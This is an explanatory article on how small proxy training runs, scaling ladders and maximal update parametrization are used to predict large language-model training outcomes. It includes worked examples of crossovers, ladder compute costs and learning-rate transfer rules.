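# Scaling ladders and hyperparameter transfer: making small training experiments predict large ones

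## Why a small experiment can favour the wrong method

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training the largest models costs so much that developers can usually do it only once. They therefore test ideas for a better network design, training procedure or choice of data on much smaller models, and use the best ones in the large model. Each small training run is called a *proxy run*, and the large run whose outcome it should predict is the *target run*. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025) report in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that data teams at frontier AI companies routinely base critical decisions about training data on proxy runs.

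Some ideas, however, help in proxy runs but not in the target run. Researchers guard against this in two ways. In a *scaling ladder*, they train a series of models of increasing size with the same recipe and test a change at every size. In *hyperparameter transfer*, they find good training settings on a small model and use a fixed rule to adapt them to larger models.

### Loss, compute and scaling laws

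A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss*, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3 nats on that token, compared with 0.69 nats at one in two. As long as the model trains on each piece of text only once, its training loss is a fair estimate of its loss on new text.

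Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers inside the network. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to estimate the compute needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N per token, so a whole run takes C ≈ 6ND FLOPs. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. A proxy run with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPs, roughly 490,000 times less.

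*Hyperparameters* are the settings researchers choose before training. They include the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the batch size (how many tokens go into each update) and the warmup (the opening phase, when the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value).

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, parameters or data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

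L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−α).

The constant L∞ is the *irreducible loss*, which the loss approaches as compute grows without limit. No model can remove it, because text is partly unpredictable. The other term, a·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. Taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log a − α·log C, a straight line with slope −α. The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a value of about 0.05 for compute, using a formula without L∞, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 percent. Slopes also differ between experimental regimes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such a law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

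### A crossover in numbers

Two hypothetical methods, A and B, have the same irreducible loss. Their reducible losses are 1.00·C^(−0.10) for A and 1.10·C^(−0.12) for B, where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's. B's reducible loss starts 10 percent higher but falls slightly faster as compute grows.

| Compute C | Reducible loss of A | Reducible loss of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
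| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 | A |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.834 | A |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.633 | A, barely |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.480 | B |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.364 | B |

The curves meet where 1.10·C^(−0.12) = 1.00·C^(−0.10), which simplifies to C^0.02 = 1.10, so C = 1.10^50, or about 117. This is the *crossover*, the compute at which two methods' loss curves meet and their ranking reverses.

A researcher with one run of each method at C = 1 would see a loss of 1.00 for A and 1.10 for B, and would drop B. The case against B looks even stronger in terms of *compute efficiency*, the compute that the baseline would need to reach a candidate's loss, divided by the compute that the candidate used. With A as the baseline, B's compute efficiency is 0.39 at C = 1, because A could reach B's loss with 39 percent of the compute. At C = 10,000 it is 2.4, so if the target run is that size, a researcher who kept A would need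 2.4 times as much compute to match B's loss.

Repeating the small runs does not help predict which method is better at C = 10,000. Two runs of the same method differ slightly because each starts from random parameter values and takes the data in random order, both controlled by a number called the seed. Kaplan and colleagues put this variation at roughly 0.02 in the loss. If that figure is a standard deviation, the difference between one run of A and one of B has a standard error of about 0.028, and the observed gap of 0.10 is 3.5 times that. With ten seeds for each method, the standard error falls to 0.009 and the gap is eleven times the standard error, so the researcher can be almost certain, correctly, that A is better at C = 1.

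*Proxy-scale bias* is the systematic error in favour of methods whose advantage is larger in small runs than in the target run. Averaging over repetitions reduces noise, which can push a comparison in either direction, but not this bias, which pushes every repetition the same way.

### When methods really improve at different rates

One source of the bias, shown in the table, is that the two methods have different slopes. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) divides one power law by another to get a ratio of errors, γ·C^Δβ, where γ is the starting gap and Δβ is the difference in rates. For B over A, the ratio is 1.10·C^(−0.02). Comparing the methods at one proxy size gives one value of this ratio, which is not enough to determine both γ and Δβ. Held and colleagues trained 255 models at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs and found crossings that a measurement at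 one size would miss. In models trained on openly licensed text, for instance, performance on Singaporean English started below performance on Nigerian English and overtook it at about 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. They were comparing two kinds of test text under one method, but the same arithmetic applies to two methods.

Evidence from small models suggests that most changes of method give a roughly constant gain as compute grows, but a few do not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. They tuned the learning rate for both and trained models of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. A comparison at small scale would have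 shown that the Transformer was better but badly understated its lead. The group also reverted four components of a modern Transformer to their early versions. The slopes hardly differed, so a comparison at one size would have worked well. Because the models were so small, applying these results to large ones requires a lot of extrapolation.

The ranking reverses only if the faster-improving method also starts behind. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a measured reversal over a small range of model sizes. With a limited stock of Wikipedia-derived text, a repetition count of 36 gave a lower loss than 24 at 35 million parameters, but at 80 million parameters 24 was better by 0.139 nat.

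### When the rival is only badly tuned

The bias can also come from a poorly chosen learning rate, whatever the methods' true slopes. In the invented example, suppose instead that with a well-chosen learning rate B's reducible loss is 0.95·C^(−0.10), 5 percent lower than A's at every size, but the researcher trains B with a learning rate chosen for A. Suppose this adds 0.15·C^(−0.5) to B's loss, a penalty that is large for small models and shrinks as they grow. At C = 1 the researcher measures 1.00 for A and 0.95 + 0.15 = 1.10 for B, the same values as before. The measured curves cross near C = 16, and at C = 10,000 B's loss is 0.380 and A's is 0.398.

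This crossover is an artefact of B's learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, B would have won at C = 1, by 0.95 to 1.00, and no larger run would have been needed. But the small-run results are identical in the two examples, so a researcher who has only those results cannot tell the two cases apart.

Real experiments show penalties of this shape. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, shortened a warmup that was too long, then tuned the batch size, the learning rate and another optimizer setting for each model size. Each of these two corrections lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nat at their smallest budgets, five times the gap in the invented example, but made little difference at their largest. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, drew hyperparameter settings at random and found that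 an arbitrary setting is more likely to spoil a small run than a large one, which probably explains the pattern. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

Researchers who compare sets of training data often make this worse by trying to be fair: they give every set identical hyperparameters, so that only the data differ. Wang and colleagues showed that small adjustments to those shared settings can change which data appear better, because the best settings depend on the data. Holding everything else fixed is normal in an *ablation*, an experiment that changes one part of a recipe, but here it favours whichever candidate the fixed settings happen to suit.

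### How two scaling laws came to disagree

The best-known mistake of this kind was about how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. It misled much of the field for about two years.

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. This result made prediction from small runs look feasible. They also concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on about twice the text. Developers followed this advice when they trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each, fewer than two per parameter.

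Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a law with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = L∞ + a/N^α + b/D^β.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" interprets the constant in its loss formula as the entropy of natural text, the next term as the loss added by a finite model, and the last as the loss added by finite training. It concludes that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute C increases, each roughly as C^0.5. Chinchilla, the model trained to test this, had the same compute budget as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

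Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong mainly because of its learning-rate schedule. That study used one long schedule for all models, so results taken partway through a run came before the learning rate had decayed. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation by reproducing the old result and then correcting one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for how the best model size grew with compute on a dataset of web text.

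| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 |
| Compute of the model's final layer counted | 0.706 |
| Warmup length matched to model size | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimizer setting tuned by model size, without decay | 0.497 |

The first row is well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw fit gave 0.88, which they adjusted for batch size to get 0.73. Decay, the suspected cause, explains very little of the difference. The larger corrections all concern small models. The final layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities, makes up a large share of a small model, and leaving it out understated model size by about 90 percent at the bottom of the range and 10 percent at the top. The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size, so small models had to train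 on more text than was optimal to finish it. This made the best model size look too small at low budgets and appear to grow too steeply with budget. With a fixed batch of about half a million tokens, the small models also got only a few hundred updates.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) also traced part of the conflict to differences in how the two studies counted. The exponents for loss against compute looked far apart too, at 0.057 for Kaplan's law and 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla's. But the studies had counted compute differently and only one had included a constant, so a quoted exponent means little unless those choices are stated with it.

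Chinchilla's law has needed corrections too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the original data and disputed the published confidence intervals. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further fitted exponent. Its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters moves away from Chinchilla's as compute grows, and the two differ a hundredfold at frontier budgets. The rule that model size and data should grow in equal proportion has held up better, at least with careful tuning. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) recovers it in particle physics, using tuned hyperparameters and larger datasets than an earlier study.

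### Why each remedy needs the other

Kaplan and colleagues had in effect built a very long ladder and still went wrong. If poor tuning hurts the smallest models in a ladder but not the larger ones, the fitted curve is too steep, and a researcher who extends it to the target run will overestimate how well that run will do. Porian and colleagues saw this in their own fits, where a power law with a constant term extrapolated well when they had tuned every model size but poorly in their other experiments.

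Good tuning without a ladder can still favour the wrong method, as in the first invented example, where A wins at C = 1 even though both methods are at their best. This problem also played a small part in the Chinchilla episode. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules for dividing compute are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and that their efficiency diverges above it. Hyperparameter transfer also requires runs at several sizes, because a transfer rule can only be checked by training a larger model. The most widely used transfer rule is maximal update parametrization (μP), which is designed to keep the best learning rate nearly constant as a network gets wider.

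The bias does the most harm to people who learn from many small experiments. A single wrong choice makes one target run less efficient, but a researcher who has watched methods like A beat methods like B in a hundred proxy runs comes to expect it and stops proposing methods like B. The same goes for an AI system that learns its research judgment from small runs. Plentiful, consistent feedback would steer it towards ideas that show gains early or happen to suit the default settings.

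## Designing a ladder of model sizes

A *rung* of a scaling ladder is a model of one size, together with its number of training tokens and its hyperparameters. Designing a ladder means choosing the smallest and largest rungs, the spacing between them, what stays the same from one rung to the next, and how far to extrapolate from the largest rung to the target run.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes these choices in unusual detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts language model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. It has 501 billion parameters, but only 23.4 billion process any given token. Training compute scales with these *active* parameters. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, using a ladder of smaller models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Reflection AI credits the method to Microsoft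 AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1. Every change to the training recipe, data mixture or numerical precision had to be tested on the ladder.

A simplified ladder makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Its five rungs have 0.375, 0.75, 1.5, 3 and 6 billion active parameters, and the target above them is a model the size of Beam.

### The smallest rung, the largest rung and the spacing

Small rungs use almost no compute and lengthen the range over which a researcher can see a trend, but they can do disproportionate harm. If two methods share an irreducible loss, the ratio of their reducible losses is γ·C^Δβ, the form that Held and colleagues used. Plotted against compute on log-log axes, this ratio is a straight line, so a researcher can measure it at every rung, fit the line by least squares and extend it to the target.

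The end points of such a line have the most leverage. On the example ladder, an error in the smallest rung's log ratio is multiplied by −0.59 in the forecast. Suppose a candidate's learning rate suits every rung except the smallest, where it makes the candidate's loss 5 percent too high relative to the baseline's. This tilts the line and makes the forecast for the target about 3 percent too low, so the candidate looks better than it is.

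Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, although its ladder starts below that size. Other researchers, including Leshem Choshen of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, trust small models more. In MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* (2025), Choshen argues that small models are not fundamentally different from large ones, because the two don't behave very differently.

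In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) gathered the losses of 485 published models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family, they fitted a law to all but the largest model, then compared the law's prediction with the largest model's actual loss near the end of training.

Predictions were usually better when the fitted models were closer in size to the target, but the effect was weak and a single odd run could cancel it. In Pythia, a family of open models, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter model sometimes made the forecast worse. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to bring the error below 10 percent. Choshen and colleagues therefore recommend training several small models rather than one larger one, and consider five a safe number. They also prefer varying both size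 and seed across models to repeating one size with several seeds, because each run then adds information about both.

The best of these forecasts were typically off by about 4 percent, which matters because loss changes so slowly with compute. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a 4 percent difference in loss corresponds to a factor of 2.3 in compute, which is larger than the effect of most changes a team would want to test. A ladder can still detect smaller effects because it compares two methods on the same rungs. Whatever makes one curve deviate from the fitted formula is likely to make the other deviate in the same direction, which cancels much of the error. Choshen and colleagues also note that their error figures may be too pessimistic for choosing between candidates.

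Equal ratios between model sizes are the natural choice for fitting a power law, which is straight on logarithmic axes, and they also take less compute than equal differences. If the five rungs of the example ladder were instead spaced evenly, at 0.375, 1.8, 3.2, 4.6 and 6 billion parameters, the ladder would need almost 50% more compute. The four largest rungs would also lie within a factor of about eleven in compute, leaving only the smallest to fix the slope at the low end.

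### Tokens per parameter

Reflection AI gives every rung the same number of training tokens per active parameter. The reason becomes clear from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = L∞ + a/N^α + b/D^β. Let each rung have D = rN tokens, where r is the fixed ratio. Training compute is then 6rN², so doubling the parameters quadruples the compute. If the two exponents are equal, as the rule of growing model and data in equal proportion implies, the reducible loss becomes

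(a + b·r^(−α))·N^(−α).

Because the bracket is the same for every rung and N is proportional to the square root of compute, the reducible loss is a single power law in compute with exponent −α/2. If r differed between rungs, the bracket would also differ, and the points would no longer lie on one curve.

The value of r matters, as does keeping it constant. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and Beam on about 1,017, which is far more than the compute-optimal rule recommends but gives a model that takes less compute to run for its quality. A ladder at 20 tokens per parameter would need about a fiftieth of the training compute of one at Beam's ratio, but it would overstate the benefit of changes that help a model learn more from each token, because a model trained on little data gains more from them. For example, if a = b and α = 0.35, a change that cuts b by 10 percent lowers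 the reducible loss by 2.6 percent at 20 tokens per parameter but by only 0.8 percent at 1,000.

Beam's ladder seems to have avoided this mismatch. Its models range from 300 million to 23.4 billion active parameters, a factor of 78. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so it would span a factor of about 6,100. That is close to the four orders of magnitude of compute over which Reflection AI reports that its losses scaled predictably. If the lower rungs had used 20 tokens per parameter, the range would have been more than five orders of magnitude.

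### Width and depth

The *width* of a Transformer is the number of values it uses to represent each token, and its *depth* is the number of layers. Beam has a width of 5,120 and a depth of 52, a ratio of about 98 to 1, and Reflection AI kept this ratio for every model in the ladder. The parameter count grows roughly as depth times width squared, so at a fixed ratio, width and depth each grow roughly as the cube root of the parameter count. A model with 78 times the parameters is only about 4.3 times as wide and 4.3 times as deep.

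To test how much a model's shape (its width and depth) matters, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. The models had 11 different widths and between 3 and 80 layers. For the same number of FLOPs, deep models reached a lower loss than wide ones. Among three models of about a billion parameters, with 8, 18 and 36 layers, accuracy on standard tests rose with depth. If a ladder's small models were shallow and its large ones deep, part of the slope of its loss curve would be due to the change in shape.

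When McLeish and colleagues counted hours of processor time, the ranking reversed and wide models did better. They attribute this to their software, which split the work within each layer across many chips and so suited wide layers. Teams with other software may see a different result. The usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token was also inaccurate for very wide or very narrow models, so the group wrote its own counting function. An error in the FLOP count moves a rung sideways on the plot, which is easy to mistake for a gain when the curve is this flat.

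Hyperparameters can vary across the ladder even when the recipe is constant. The best learning rate changes with model size and token horizon (the total number of tokens in a run). Reflection AI uses a fitted formula to set it for each rung.

### Matching the target run's repeated data

Even when every rung trains on the same proportions of code, web pages and scientific text, the small models may repeat less data than the target model. High-quality text is scarce, so large runs go through some sources several times. A small run needs far fewer tokens and can draw them from the same sources without repeating any.

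Reflection AI corrects for this with *data-limited subsampling*, which builds on earlier work on repeated data by Muennighoff and colleagues. Before training a rung, the team shrinks the available text in proportion to the rung's token horizon, D. If a source has U distinct tokens and makes up a share w of the mixture, training passes through it wD/U times, so shrinking U and D by the same factor keeps the number of passes the same.

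Suppose a target run trains on 20 trillion tokens and draws a fifth of them from a source with 1 trillion distinct tokens, so it goes through that source four times. One rung of the ladder trains on 1 trillion tokens in total, a twentieth of the target run's count.

| | Target run | Rung with the full pool | Rung with the reduced pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens in total | 20 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
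| Training tokens from this source | 4 trillion | 200 billion | 200 billion |
| Distinct tokens available | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 50 billion |
| Passes through the source | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

With the full pool, the small model would train on a fifth of the source once. To reproduce the target's conditions, the team keeps a random twentieth of the source, 50 billion tokens, and trains the model on it four times.

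The difference matters most when a team is deciding how strictly to filter its data. Suppose the team considers keeping only the better half of this source. The target run would then have 500 billion distinct tokens and go through them eight times. A rung with access to the full filtered pool would need only 200 billion tokens and wouldn't repeat any, so the stricter filter would seem to improve the text with no drawback. With data-limited subsampling, the rung has 25 billion distinct tokens and goes through them eight times, so its loss includes the effect of the extra repetition. That effect grows with the number of passes. Choshen and colleagues calculate from the data of Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes hardly change the loss, while 14 passes change it by about 8 percent and 44 passes by about 50 percent.

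Without the correction, small runs would favour small, high-quality datasets over large, varied ones. This is proxy-scale bias, and adding ordinary rungs would not have removed it from Beam's ladder. Beam went through its code 2.32 times on average, its scientific and technical text 2.11 times and its English web text 1.51 times. But at Beam's ratio of tokens to parameters, a model with 6 billion active parameters would need about 2.2 trillion tokens of code, and Reflection AI had 3.6 trillion, so even the top rung would not have repeated any code.

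Results can still differ between rungs when the number of passes is matched. Reflection AI sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers and tested how many of the best ones to keep, repeating them more often when it kept fewer. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers, and the largest models tested did best with the top six. Larger models may lose more from repetition, as the reversal between 35 and 80 million parameters in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* also suggests. The company kept nine tiers for Beam because the target run was much longer than any in the test. It chose nine by judging where the trend was heading, and no rung had confirmed that choice.

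### The gap to the target, and what it costs to narrow it

Beam's top rung had about a quarter of the target's active parameters and, at the same number of tokens per parameter, about a fifteenth of its compute. Choshen and colleagues found that forecasts could be reliable over wider gaps, including one for a Pythia model 34 times larger than those in the fit. But they were forecasting the loss of a single recipe, which tolerates larger errors than predicting which of two nearly equal recipes will do better.

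Narrowing the gap takes much more compute because compute grows with the square of model size. The table gives the compute required for the example ladder, which uses Beam's 1,017 tokens per parameter at every rung and has a target run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute in FLOPs | Share of target run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 billion | 0.38 trillion | 8.6 × 10^20 | 0.03% |
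| 0.75 billion | 0.76 trillion | 3.4 × 10^21 | 0.10% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.41% |
| 3 billion | 3.1 trillion | 5.5 × 10^22 | 1.6% |
| 6 billion | 6.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 6.6% |
| Whole ladder | | 2.9 × 10^23 | 8.8% |

The top rung accounts for three quarters of the ladder's total compute. Leaving out the two largest rungs cuts that total from 8.8 percent of the target run's compute to 0.54 percent, but makes the forecast less precise. If σ is the random error in the log ratio at each rung, the standard error of the forecast at the target is 1.3σ with all five rungs and 3.6σ with the bottom three. Adding two more rungs between 0.375 and 1.5 billion parameters to those three would only reduce it to 3.2σ. A wide range of model sizes that ends near the target reduces the error more. These figures assume that the log ratio follows a straight line, and the further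 the line extends beyond the data, the more the forecast depends on that assumption.

Testing every change on every rung would take too much compute. A hundred changes tested on all five rungs would use as much as nearly nine target runs, not counting runs for tuning hyperparameters. Testing them on only the bottom three rungs would use about half of one target run. Reflection AI periodically bundled many proposals together and trained the bundle on the next-largest rung. If the result matched the projection from the smaller rungs, the bundle became the new baseline. This spreads the compute for a large run over many changes, and it reveals changes that help separately but conflict when combined. However, a change that has stopped helping at the larger size can go unnoticed if the others in the bundle make up for it.

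A team can also avoid extrapolating over model size by training the target model itself for part of its planned run. Choshen and colleagues found that a reliable forecast from a partial run takes up to 30 percent of the full run. That is more than three times the compute of the example ladder, and it tests only one recipe, so this method makes more sense as a check on a decision already made.

### Choosing which runs to pay for

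Researchers can get many measurements from one training run by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Choshen and colleagues found that forecasts improved when they fitted their laws to intermediate checkpoints as well as final ones. Leaving out checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training, where the loss is erratic, cut the error for some model families, including OPT and Pythia, from above 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. Intermediate checkpoints are less useful on a ladder with constant tokens per parameter. A model halfway through its run has trained on half as many tokens per parameter as a finished one, so its loss belongs on a different curve. Researchers can use that loss to fit a formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, but not to fit a simple curve of loss against compute.

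The choice of checkpoints can also change the conclusion. McLeish and colleagues saved more than 4,000 checkpoints and used different subsets to estimate how fast the best model size grows with compute. One of their methods fits a line to the sizes of the models with the lowest loss at each level of compute. It gave an exponent of 0.46 with all the checkpoints, but 0.80 with only those beyond 120 billion tokens. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the lower exponent implies a model about 8 times larger, and the higher one a model about 40 times larger. The exponent changed less, from 0.70 to 0.75, when they fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens.

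McLeish and colleagues also tried a subset of five models, the number that Choshen and colleagues call safe in their guide. They picked five of their own models that resembled models in the Chinchilla study and fitted each group separately. The exponent fell by 0.06 in their own data and rose by 0.10 in the Chinchilla data. Five models can still be enough to forecast the loss, even when they are too few to locate the best model size, because a model somewhat too large or too small has nearly the same loss as the best one.

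*ScAn-Bench* (2026) directly tests strategies for choosing runs. Repeating real experiments many times would take far too much compute, so the benchmark simulates them with a statistical model that predicts the loss of any new configuration. This model is fitted to more than 1,000 training runs of language models and as many of models that match images with text. A hundred simulated language-model runs take 17 seconds of processor time, compared with about 3,500 GPU hours for real ones. Each strategy has a search budget and cannot use any run larger than a twentieth of the target's compute. The benchmark then compares the strategy's forecast with the best loss at the target.

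Two of the four strategies tested are grids. One trains a fixed set of model sizes for varying lengths, and the other fixes a set of compute budgets and varies the model size within each. The third strategy is random search, and the fourth, CARBS, is an adaptive search that uses the results so far to pick the next run.

No combination of search strategy and fitting method was best everywhere. CARBS found good configurations quickly, but it concentrated its runs around them and predicted the best model size at the target poorly. The grids, which use much of their budget on clearly suboptimal configurations, predicted it well. Finding the best small model and finding a trend therefore require different runs, and a team that reuses its tuning runs as a ladder may find them too concentrated around good configurations to predict the trend well.

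These results are limited because the language models in *ScAn-Bench* have at most a billion parameters. The simulated losses also have a typical error of 0.27 on runs not used in the fit, which is too large to resolve small differences between strategies.

The benchmark also includes a more ambitious task, which is to use small runs to predict the target's learning rate and other optimizer settings along with its size. Random search did better than CARBS at this for every budget tested. But the method fitted a separate trend line to each setting, as if the settings did not affect one another, and for the image-and-text models it produced a configuration that performed badly.

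## Transferring hyperparameters with maximal update parametrization

Trying ten learning rates on every rung of the example ladder would take 88 percent as much compute as the target run. With hyperparameter transfer, a team needs to do this search on only one rung. Maximal update parametrization (μP) gives formulas for adjusting the result to networks of other widths, and later work extends them to depth and to newer types of layers.

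A *parametrization* here is a rule for changing the initial weights, the learning rates and any fixed multipliers as a network grows. Most deep-learning software defaults to *standard parametrization*, under which the best learning rate depends on the network's width.

### Why the best learning rate drifts with width

A hidden layer takes in n numbers, where n is the width, and multiplies them by an n × n matrix of weights W. Each output is a sum of n products:

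y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … + W_in·x_n.

Before training, the weights are random with a mean of zero, so the products of weights and inputs have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum grows only as √n, where n is the width. Standard parametrization gives the weights a variance of 1/n, or a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the outputs at a typical size of about 1 at any width.

Training updates don't cancel in the same way. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step. For a single token, the gradient of W_ij is the input x_j times an error signal g_i from the layers above. Adam therefore changes W_ij by about −η·sign(g_i)·sign(x_j). If the network then processes the same token again, the output has changed by

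Δy_i = −η·sign(g_i)·(|x_1| + |x_2| + … + |x_n|).

All n terms have the same sign, so the change grows in proportion to n. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the change is about 0.8·η·n. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes the output by 0.2 at a width of 256 and by 3.3 at a width of 4,096. The output started at a size of about 1, so the step is a modest correction in the narrow network but about three times the initial output in the wide one. Real batches contain many different tokens, which makes the constant smaller than 0.8, but the inputs are still correlated, so the change still grows with n.

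The output changes by the same amount at every width only if η·n stays constant, so the learning rate of a hidden layer should be proportional to 1/n.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, measured how the best learning rate changes with width under standard parametrization. For small image classifiers trained with plain gradient descent, it shifted by about a factor of ten across widths from 256 to 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest or made its training diverge. The best rate also shifted with width for transformers trained with Adam.

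Lowering the learning rate of the whole network does not solve the problem, because not every layer sums over the width. The embedding table holds one vector of n numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the network just looks up that vector. An Adam step moves each of those numbers by η at any width. If a team makes a network 16 times wider and divides every learning rate by 16, the hidden layers behave as before but the embeddings learn 16 times more slowly. Yang and colleagues saw the effect of this mismatch in a Transformer with a width of 8,192. Even with the best single learning rate, the standard version ended with a higher loss than the μP version.

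### The rules for each kind of weight

μP follows from three requirements. The values inside the network should keep the same typical size at every width throughout training, the network's output should stay bounded, and every weight matrix should change as much as it can without making training unstable. The last requirement gives the method its name. Yang and Hu had derived the rules for plain gradient descent in earlier work, and *Tensor Programs V* added the version for Adam.

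The output weights turn the n numbers of the last layer into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Each logit is a sum over the width, so the learning rate must fall as 1/n, just as in a hidden layer. The initial weights must also be smaller than usual. Training shifts the last layer's values into line with the output weights, because the gradients for the layers below pass through those weights. If the output weights have a typical size of 1/√n, the n aligned products add up to about √n, which grows with width. A typical size of 1/n, or a variance of 1/n², keeps the sum about the same at every width. The hidden matrices can keep their usual variance of 1/n, since a large random matrix with this variance can at most roughly double a vector's length, however well the vector lines up with it.

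μP also changes attention, for a similar reason. A Transformer computes how much weight one token gives another by multiplying the matching entries of a query vector and a key vector, each with d entries, and adding up the products. The standard design divides this sum by √d, because that is how the sum grows when the vectors are unrelated. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so the sum grows as d, and μP divides by d instead.

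The table gives the full rules for Adam. In it, m is the new width divided by the width of the small base model, and each entry multiplies the base model's value.

| Part of the network | Initialization variance | Learning rate | Multiplier on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, biases and normalization gains | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden weights | 1/m | 1/m | 1 |
| Output weights | 1/m² | 1/m | 1 |
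| Output weights, equivalent form | 1 | 1 | 1/m |
| Attention scores | | | 1/d instead of 1/√d |

Standard parametrization keeps all the learning rates constant and reduces the variance of the output weights by only a factor of m. The two rows for output weights describe the same training run because, under Adam, multiplying a matrix's multiplier by any number and dividing its initial size and learning rate by that number doesn't change what the network computes. The equivalent form suits the many language models that use one matrix for both embeddings and output weights, because both uses then have the same initialization and learning rate.

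Yang and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why such rescaling stabilizes the optimum. Suppose a researcher wants the number c that minimizes the average of some function of c·(x_1 + … + x_n), where the x's are random with mean zero. The sum grows as √n, so the best c shrinks as n increases. If the researcher writes c as α/√n and searches over α instead, the best α settles to a fixed value, so a search at small n gives the answer for large n. A network has many such numbers, and they interact. Rescaling only the learning rate is not enough, because the quantities left unscaled would shift its best value.

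### A transfer from width 256 to width 4,096

Suppose a search at a width of 256 finds a best learning rate of 0.008. The target model has the same depth and a width of 4,096, so the ratio m is 16. Both models have four attention heads, so the length d of each query and key grows from 64 to 1,024. The attention multiplier is √64/d, which matches the standard design at the base width.

| Quantity | Width 256 | Width 4,096 under μP | Width 4,096 under standard parametrization |
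|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Hidden learning rate | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| Output learning rate | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| Standard deviation of initial hidden weights | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Standard deviation of initial output weights | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.0156 |
| Attention multiplier | 0.125 | 0.0078 | 0.031 |

The initial embeddings keep the same standard deviation. The estimate 0.8·η·n gives a change of up to 1.6 in a hidden layer's output after one step, both in the small model and in the large model with the transferred learning rate. If the large model used the small model's learning rate unchanged, the estimate would be up to 26.

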